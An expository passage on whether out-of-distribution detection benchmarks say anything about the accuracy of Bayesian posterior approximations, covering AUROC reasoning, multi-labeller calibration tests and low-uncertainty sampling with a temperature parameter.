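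If two methods use different features, the better detector may simply have features that separate the two datasets, as the earlier results on ImageNet-21K pretraining suggest. Starting both methods from the same pretrained network removes this source of confusion. Methods that constrain the features to preserve distances create the same problem. Even with a common starting point, an ensemble may score well because it makes better predictions overall. *probly* found this in active learning, where a method chooses which examples people should label next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles that picked examples at random matched a single network that picked them by its uncertainty.

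A method's uncertainty can be useless for OOD detection but still useful for another purpose. On CIFAR-10, the SubEnsemble method had OOD AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.498, no better than chance. Yet when *probly* let each method decline to answer its most uncertain test cases, SubEnsemble did slightly better than the single network. The two results can both be right because the second test used total uncertainty instead of epistemic uncertainty.

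### The case for the benchmark

Someone who needs to flag unfamiliar inputs may not care whether the posterior is right. AUROC on realistic unfamiliar data is then the right measure, and the method with the higher score is the better choice, even if its posterior is wrong.

The benchmark can also provide some evidence about inference. D'Angelo and Henning accept that testing approximations on OOD problems would make sense if researchers could find problems on which the exact posterior does especially well. They also note that researchers usually use the same architecture and weight prior for every method they compare, which rules out some other explanations for a difference in scores.

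Whether a high AUROC is evidence for or against an approximation depends on how well the exact posterior detects out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose it detects them well on some test, so that 80% of good approximations and 50% of poor ones get a high AUROC. A high AUROC then multiplies the odds that an approximation is good by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a low one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A low AUROC is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, as in the two-cluster problem. If the exact posterior detects badly, perhaps only 30% of good approximations would get a high AUROC. With poor ones still at 50%, a high AUROC would multiply the odds by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it would count against the approximation.

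Researchers can compare predictions directly with a reference where one exists, though the difficulty of direct tests is another argument for the benchmark. A shirt has no correct digit, so nobody can check a digit classifier's prediction for it against a label, and running HMC on every new network takes far too much computation. In the two-cluster problem, where the exact variance is 0.93, a direct comparison would show that an approximation with a variance of 0.04 is wrong, even though both have an AUROC of 1. The HMC study also released its samples so that others could evaluate methods that need less computation against them. A researcher could use these samples to compare predictions for individual pictures of house numbers, although the chains may not have converged there.

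*probly* runs another direct test on familiar inputs, using images that several people have labelled. If 70% of the labellers give a cell image one label and 30% give it another, those shares estimate the true p(y | x). The test checks whether a method's range of predictions contains these probabilities. The credal wrapper was at or near the top of every column for OOD detection, but its range contained these probabilities for 2.9% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23.3% of a small set of MRI scans and 29.6% of synthetic images of coloured shapes.

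This test is strict because every class has to fall within its range at once, with a tolerance of only 0.005. The mouse images also have only about 15 labels each, so the estimated probabilities are noisy, and the networks differ from those in the OOD tests. Still, the low figures are a reason to doubt that a high OOD ranking implies accurate uncertainty in general.

### Sampling from regions of low uncertainty

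D'Angelo and Henning propose reversing the usual test by looking for inputs on which the model is certain and checking whether these resemble the training data. No collection of test datasets can cover all unfamiliar inputs, because these include everything outside the training distribution. Testing a digit classifier on images of clothing, for example, doesn't show how it responds to handwritten letters or random patterns.

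To find such inputs, they treat the standard deviation of the function, σ(x), as an energy and draw samples from a distribution proportional to

exp(−σ(x)/T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the sampling favours low uncertainty. If the model is certain only on familiar inputs, the samples should look like training inputs. A statistical measure of the difference between the two sets could replace visual inspection.

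One use of the idea was demonstrated on a one-dimensional curve split into left and right halves. A Gaussian process was fitted to the left half, then used to label inputs sampled from its regions of low uncertainty. A new model was fitted to these artificial examples and only the real data from the right half. The result looked much like a model fitted to all the real data. The kernel was that of a cosine network, whose uncertainty resembles that of an RBF kernel.

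The choice of temperature matters more in larger spaces. Suppose σ(x) is 0.1 in the region containing the data and 1 everywhere else, and that region is 1% of the space. With T = 1, the value D'Angelo and Henning used for the curve, only about 2.4% of samples would land in the region. With T = 0.1, 98.8% would. If the region were a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, as could easily happen with images, T would have to be below about 0.004 for most samples to land in it. At that temperature, a difference of 0.01 in σ(x) changes the sampling density by a factor of about 12, so small errors in the uncertainty would strongly affect the samples.

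For a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a prior variance of 1, they suggest a different energy, −log(1 − σ(x)²). With T = 1, this makes the sampling density proportional to 1 − σ(x)², which goes to zero wherever the variance returns to its prior value. Volume then matters much less, but the quality of the samples still depends on how well the kernel measures similarity between inputs.

None of the kernels tested on the two-digit MNIST tasks gave uncertainty suitable for this kind of sampling. The RBF kernel failed because it relies on pixel distance, and the infinite ReLU network failed because the images with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits. The ReLU network had detected clothing images as out-of-distribution almost perfectly, so sampling exposed a problem that the usual benchmark had missed.

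The reverse test checks whether uncertainty follows the distribution of inputs, a stricter version of what OOD benchmarks measure. It doesn't check whether inference is accurate. The infinite ReLU network's posterior failed the test even though it was exact. If an approximation to that posterior passed because its most certain images all looked like digits, it would have to differ from the exact posterior.
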